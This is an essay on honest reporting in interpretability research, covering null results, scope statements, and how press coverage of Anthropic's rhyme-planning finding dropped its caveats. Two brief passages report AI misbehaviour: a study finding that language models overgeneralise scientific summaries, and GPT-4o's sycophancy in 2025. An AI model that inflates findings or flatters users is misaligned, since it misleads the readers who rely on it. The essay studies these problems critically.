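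Researchers often don't write up null results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a 2014 study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists the usual reasons: reviewers reject such papers, writing them takes time from other work, and few people cite them.

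*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports all 141 hypotheses that the researchers tested about the internals of models trained on biological data. About 70 were clearly negative and 30 inconclusive. Of the 40 that leaned positive, roughly 27 survived the main control and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one. A paper that reported only the hypotheses that survived the strictest control could have described each one accurately, but readers would not have known how many hypotheses had been tested to find them.

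### Where null results can appear

Researchers now have more places to publish failures than they did when the autoencoder results came out. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added "Negative Results" to the contribution types that authors can choose for its main track. Such a paper's main contribution must be to understanding a negative result, so reporting only that something didn't work is unlikely to be enough.

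BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, is a more natural place for a failed replication. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) included a peer-reviewed track for reproducing established interpretability results, with papers of up to six pages. The workshop's reproducibility challenge welcomed negative results in every track (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The version of the call published by the ACL, the main association for research on language processing, encouraged random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other datasets and models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited work at any stage (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), which suits a result that is not yet a full paper. The 2026 deadlines have passed, so authors will need to check the next calls.

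Some journals judge papers more on soundness than on novelty. *PLOS ONE* has long done this, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested.

Laboratories can also publish short research notes. Smith and colleagues presented their results as "snippets" that they didn't consider suitable for a paper, and the forum's editors promoted the post partly because it reported negative results. Notes are quick to write and can include partly explained failures, but they aren't formally peer reviewed and are easy to lose track of. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) complain that replications and small counter-results are scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. They propose a shared platform where researchers could attach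 such results to the original claims and revise them at any time, though they acknowledge that it would depend on people using it.

A fixed format makes a null result easier to find and compare, wherever it is published. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) suggests recording the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, origin of the data and a link to any preregistration. The proposal is aimed at AI systems that plan experiments from the published literature and would otherwise repeat unrecorded failures, but human researchers have the same problem.

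### Predictions before a result

Outsiders usually can't tell which experiments a laboratory tried and left out of a paper, but they can publish their predictions of what the paper will contain before it appears. In early May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. He gave the lowest probability, 5%, to making arbitrary edits to a model's behaviour, rather than edits chosen because the autoencoder made them easy.

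When the paper came out later that month, Casper judged that it had done three of the ten things. Casper had given those three probabilities above 50% and the other seven probabilities below 50%. The probabilities added up to 3.74, which is how many of the ten Casper expected the paper to do. Casper scored the paper as the number it did minus the number expected, which came to −0.74, and concluded that it had underperformed.

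That conclusion is weak, since three is one of the two whole numbers closest to 3.74. The list more usefully showed what was missing, above all evidence that autoencoders could compete with existing methods on practical tasks. A missing experiment is not a null result, because the researchers may never have tried it, but it gives others a reason to run it. Smith and colleagues reported one such comparison ten months later.

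Later in 2024, Casper made similar predictions about the next autoencoder paper from any of three companies. A member of Google DeepMind's team objected that "the next paper" depends on how researchers divide up their work, and recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date. Having someone else score the predictions would also help, since Casper had to judge which experiments counted.

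Predictions can also show how surprising a null result is. At about the same time, a public forecast gave autoencoders a 63% chance of beating baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought that was too low. The 2025 failures were informative partly because well-informed people had expected success.

### Objections to publishing more nulls

If null results earn publications, researchers may produce them with weak tests. A test can easily miss a real effect if it uses too few prompts, the wrong layer or poor labels, and AxBench shows that even a careful benchmark can underestimate a method. Reviewers therefore have reason to demand a positive control and a stated detection limit. Without them, reviewers should label the result "invalid test" or "not recovered", and neither label should count against the original claim.

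Writing a paper on a null result also takes time that researchers could spend on more promising work. Most failed experiments don't warrant a paper, and a one-page note with the data would be enough for many of them. A full write-up is most worthwhile when the failure contradicts a published claim, or when other teams are likely to try the same experiment.

A more serious danger is that readers will treat a null result on a small model as a verdict on large ones. In Ma and Rui's study of rhymes, the line break mattered in the largest Gemma model but not in the smaller ones. Someone who had tested only the small models could have correctly reported that the line break had almost no effect in them, but the title "Language models do not plan rhymes" would have been as much of an overclaim as any in the positive literature. Papers reporting null results should also state their scope, including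 the model's size in the abstract, if not in the title.

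## Writing results that outsiders can follow without inflating them

Many people who hear about an interpretability result will read only the paper's title and first sentence. They won't see a limitations section at the end, so the main limits need to appear next to the main claim. A scope statement does this in a few lines. The table uses invented results to show its six parts for a researcher who wants to announce "we found the model's grief neuron".

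| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and size | Model A, 8 billion parameters |
| Component | One neuron in layer 17, when its activation is positive |
| Inputs | English short stories |
| Share of cases | Active in 82 of 100 stories about a death; about 70% of the passages that activate it are about grief |
| Kind of evidence | Recorded activations, plus an ablation that reduced mentions of grief by a fifth |
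| Main rival explanation | The neuron may respond to funerals and hospitals, whatever the characters feel |

Written out, this is still easy for a layperson to read:

> Model A, a fairly small language model (8 billion parameters), has about 459,000 small computing units called neurons, one of which is active mostly on passages about grief. It was active in 82 of 100 English stories about a death, and about 70% of the passages that activated it were about grief. Switching it off reduced mentions of grief by a fifth, so other parts of the model probably contribute too. The neuron may respond to funerals and hospitals rather than to grief itself.

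"We found" had to be removed because it suggests that the neuron's role was already settled and the researcher only had to locate it. "Is active mostly on" describes what the researcher measured. "The" became "one" because most mentions of grief remained after the researcher ablated the neuron. "Passages about grief" is better than "the model's grief neuron", which could make readers imagine a model that grieves. "Neuron" is the correct term, but it needs a short explanation because many readers will picture a brain cell. Giving the number of neurons tells readers how many candidates the researcher could have searched.

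The layer number and the activation threshold can go in the methods section. How much detail to keep depends on the reader. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, advises researchers to decide who their audience is. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and has little use for a list of pixels.

It also helps to separate findings from inferences, so that readers can accept a finding while questioning what is inferred from it. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reporting rigour, or how clearly researchers communicate their findings, from interpretative rigour, or whether their inferences are justified. For example, "Switching it off reduced mentions of grief by a fifth" is a finding, while "other parts of the model probably contribute too" is an inference.

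### How the rhyme finding lost its qualifications

Anthropic's finding about Claude's rhymes is an example of a claim separated from its qualification. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the model "often" activates features for possible rhymes before it writes the line. They said in a footnote that they found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated.

Anthropic highlighted three findings in its announcement for general readers, published the same day. It wrote that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, and that "on occasion" Claude gives a plausible argument designed to agree with the user. It also wrote that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", without indicating how often this happens.

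The company told readers that the evidence came from poetry, and that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation and may produce artifacts. These warnings are fair, but readers could not learn from them that the planning features appeared in only half of the poems.

The journalists who covered the finding didn't mention that figure either. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the authors, pointed out on the forum Hacker News that the two technical papers ran to about 150 pages. A reporter writing that day was unlikely to reach the footnote.

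Some accounts also added claims. Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* told *TIME* readers that the researchers could see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. This is fair for the neurons, since researchers can record every activation, but wrong for the features and circuits, which the team reconstructed with a second model that only approximates Claude. IBM described researchers "watching these processes unfold in real time", although Anthropic had said that understanding even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort.

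Kahn's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, prematurely extended the findings to "probably most other LLMs". In *Where's the Plan?*, changing the activations at the line break redirected the rhyme in only one of fourteen open models. But Kahn's article was more careful than the announcement in one respect, because it explained that the method doesn't capture how attention shifts. This matters for rhymes because attention is how information stored at the line break can reach the end of the next line.

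The headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* added that AI "secretly plans ahead". The model hadn't written down its plans for the poems, but the study gave no sign that it was concealing them. The article also quoted Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, as saying that planning ahead is "probably happening all over the place". Batson presented this as a guess, but he was generalising too.

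| Account | Wording about planning | "About half" of the poems | Limits of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Model "often" activates features for possible rhymes early | In a footnote | In the introduction |
| Anthropic, announcement | Claude "will plan" many words ahead | Missing | After the list of findings |
| Perrigo | Researchers "observed Claude planning ahead" | Missing | Near the end |
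| Kahn | Claude learns "some longer-range planning" for certain tasks | Missing | Near the end, in more detail |
| VentureBeat | Models "plan ahead when writing poetry" | Missing | Near the end |

The most important qualification was therefore gone before any journalist wrote about the finding. A qualification was also lost from the result on how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude works out "Texas" as an intermediate step, and that this reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut from the question to the answer. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", so a reader would conclude that the shortcut played no part.

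### What research on press releases and AI summaries found

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 related news stories. A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The study found little evidence that exaggeration increased news coverage.

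The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. It also measured exaggeration against the original paper, so it didn't count claims that the paper itself had exaggerated. A similar comparison in interpretability would miss part of the problem, because many papers in the field make claims that go beyond their experiments.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams et al., 2019) randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine British press offices to four groups. One group got headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. Another got an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third got both changes, and a control group got neither.

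News outlets covered the cautious versions about as often as the others. They covered 55% of the releases assigned to matched claims and 55% of the rest. They covered 53% of the releases assigned to explicit statements and 56% of the rest. Caveats may still reduce coverage slightly, but these results are evidence against the common belief that they stop outlets from covering a story.

It is less clear how much the changes improved the news. Press offices in all groups had started to write more cautiously, which made any effect harder to detect, and news headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with the treatment and 52% without it. In a non-randomised comparison based on what each release contained, the caveat appeared in about 20% of news stories if the release had one and in almost none if it didn't. Most stories left the caveat out even when the release included it, which is a good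 reason to state the limit in the claim itself.

Both studies concern health news in Britain. An AI company announcing research on its own product has a commercial interest that a university press office mostly lacks, and its announcements reach many readers directly. But changing "is associated with" to "causes" closely resembles changing "is decodable from" to "uses", so it is reasonable to expect the same direction of effect for interpretability, though not the same percentages.

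Many people now learn about research from language models' summaries. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked them for conclusions broader than the original, such as "the treatment works" when the study found that it had worked in one group of patients. The worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking models for accuracy tended to make them overgeneralise more.

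The odds that a model's summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times those for a summary written by a person. The ratio between the percentages is smaller. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the model summaries, or about 55%, which is less than three times the human rate.

The models in that study included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which developers have since replaced several times, so the rates may be quite different now. An author can ask a few current models to summarise the abstract and check whether the summaries include the name of the model studied and the share of cases. If either is missing, the author can move it into the abstract's first sentence.

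### Rewriting "the model plans its poems like a writer"

Using the evidence on Claude, a bounded version could read:

> Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, sometimes plans the end of a rhyming line before writing it. We say the model "plans" when it already has a signal for the last word before it starts the line, and changing this signal changes the line. We found such signals in about half of the poems we examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or our tools may have missed the signal. When we added a signal for a different word in 25 poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

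| Original | Rewrite | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model" | "Claude 3.5 Haiku" | Similar tests on other models gave different results |
| "plans" | "sometimes plans", with a definition | The features appeared in about half of the poems, and the everyday word covers much more than the experiment tested |
| "its poems" | "the end of a rhyming line" | The researchers looked one line ahead, not at a whole poem's theme or structure |
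| "like a writer" | Deleted | Nobody tested whether Claude judges its options or changes its mind, as writers do |

"Signal" replaces "transcoder feature", which would take a paragraph to explain. It is less exact, but it doesn't claim more.

The definition is worth the extra length because without it readers supply their own. On Hacker News, one reader of the announcement accepted "think" as a metaphor but objected to "planning ahead", arguing that a language model has "nowhere to put a plan". The second sentence of the rewrite would have answered this objection, which is mistaken because the model can store information at the line break and read it at later positions.

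Researchers also use "plan" for looking ahead by very different distances, from one word to a whole line of verse. In an online comment, one of Anthropic's researchers described Claude's choice of "An" before "astronomer" as "very, very small scale planning". Without a definition, readers can't tell which distance is meant.

The abstract of *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* is a good example. It gives a strict definition of planning, the positive result on "an accountant" and the finding that even large models "seldom plan far ahead" when they complete couplets. People who read only the abstract will still learn about both the positive result and its limits.

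### Labels, diagrams and mental verbs

Careful text doesn't help much if the feature labels in the figures mislead readers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the short names of their features are "very rough interpretations and miss considerable detail". One feature helps Claude add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but it is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. If a journal's volume 36 appeared in 1995, the feature helps predict the final 5, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal began, 1959, ends in 9. "Adds 6 and 9" is a fair label, but readers wouldn't guess from it that the feature is active in these tables and citations.

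One line the team published from its test on 25 poems, written with the "rabbit" feature injected, ends in "a timid hare". Perhaps the feature stands partly for the animal and not only for the word, but a reader who sees only the label has no reason to consider that possibility.

Authors can print some of a feature's odd or weak activations next to the strongest ones and say where the label came from. A caption might read: "One author chose this label after reading the 20 strongest examples. It correctly predicted activity in 85 of 100 new passages, while a label borrowed from another feature was right for 60." The comparison matters because even a wrong label can score well. It also helps to choose labels before measuring the effects of interventions, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

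Circuit diagrams need the same care. The team drew its diagrams by removing the less influential features from a graph and grouping the rest by hand into boxes, which it calls "subjectively determined simplifications". One such group contains the features that Claude uses in several languages to find the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts (English, French and Chinese), but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs. The three diagrams still look almost the same, which suggests that Claude uses the same features each time.

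A diagram can also lack an important arrow. In the French example, a crucial interaction between the features for "opposite" and "large" seems to work by changing what the model attends to, and the method can't trace such changes. An author could print the number of features in each box, state how much of the effect the diagram leaves out, and link to the full graph. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, so a determined reader could check how the features were grouped.

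Mental verbs are harder to fix because specialists use them among themselves without confusion. Maar and colleagues, for example, write that a model that rationalises a wrong answer must have been "entertaining" that answer beforehand. A specialist will take this to mean that the model represented the answer early, but an outsider may imagine the model thinking it over.

Some writers put a word in quotation marks to warn that it isn't quite literal, but readers can't tell from the marks which part of its meaning to drop. Anthropic wrote that Claude "began 'thinking'" of rhymes before starting the line, but elsewhere in the same announcement it wrote of "how models like Claude think", without the marks. It is usually clearer to replace the verb with what the researchers observed, such as "features for 'rabbit' became active".

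When a Hacker News reader complained of an "overdose" of such language, Olah replied that the post was for a non-technical audience and pointed to the papers. That explains the style, but people without technical training are also the least able to tell when not to take it literally. Another reader called the post a great summary for non-experts and thought that most of the human terms were just the standard shorthand. A familiar verb makes a mechanism easier to grasp, provided that the writer also describes the mechanism.

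The choice of example affects how human a model seems. Steel (2025), who teaches English at Oxford, argues that verse is easy to automate because rhyme and metre are relatively simple algorithms and readers of poetry tolerate arbitrary content. Programmers were generating verse in the 1950s. This doesn't weaken the evidence from inside Claude, which concerns when the model represents a word, not how good the couplet is. But a reader may find "AI plans its poems" more impressive than "AI plans its choice between 'a' and 'an'" for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

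### The case for vivid claims

Researchers have good reasons not to be too cautious. They compete for students, funding and attention with people who build better models, and a paper full of qualifications may attract none of these. A vivid result can also improve public debate. Olah told Perrigo that some people believe AI models understand just as people do, while others see fancy autocomplete, and that both groups lack the language to talk about mechanisms. A memorable account of one mechanism could give them that language. A headline about secret planning would probably just reinforce the first group's belief and annoy the people who see autocomplete.

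Reporting standards should also allow for exploratory work. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to show that their findings lead to useful decisions, yet they call exploratory research "imperative to drive the field forward". A researcher who has to rule out every alternative explanation before describing a strange neuron may never describe it. Stating the scope of a finding takes much less work, and a sentence like "we saw this in one poem and have not tested others" is enough.

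In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) makes the broadest case for the field's ambitions. Potts, who co-wrote the reply in the dispute over patching, is surprised by how readily people dismiss interpretability and recommends judging it "claim by claim". Some sceptics think large networks are too complex to explain. Potts answers that people built these networks, which are closed, deterministic systems, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to explain.

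Potts responds to the criticism that interpretability hasn't improved any models by listing cases in which it did. In 2013, researchers used a method for visualising an image classifier to build a better one, and the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text, later led to better designs for another type of network. These examples are persuasive, but Potts also counts the informal analysis behind all major innovations as interpretability. With such a wide definition, the claim that interpretability leads to progress could hardly turn out false, so sceptics are unlikely to accept it.

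Potts finds the last objection, that interpretability hasn't made AI safer, the hardest. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. Potts wrote, "I still don't have a success story to point to here." The situation has improved now that Google and Anthropic monitor the internal activity of deployed models.

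This admission probably makes the rest of Potts's case more convincing, because it shows readers that the author doesn't defend every claim. But if people judge interpretability claim by claim, each exaggerated claim that proves wrong gives them a reason to doubt the next result.

Too much hedging can be inaccurate as well as dull. A writer anxious about overclaiming might write, "Certain features may potentially be associated with aspects of what could be described as planning in some contexts." This omits that the researchers intervened and that the last word changed, and it is so vague that no experiment could contradict it. "We added a signal for 'rabbit' or 'green' in 25 poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time" makes a stronger claim and is easier to check. The writer can also keep the carrot and the starving rabbit, since a vivid example doesn't exaggerate the result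 if the writer says how many other poems showed the same effect.
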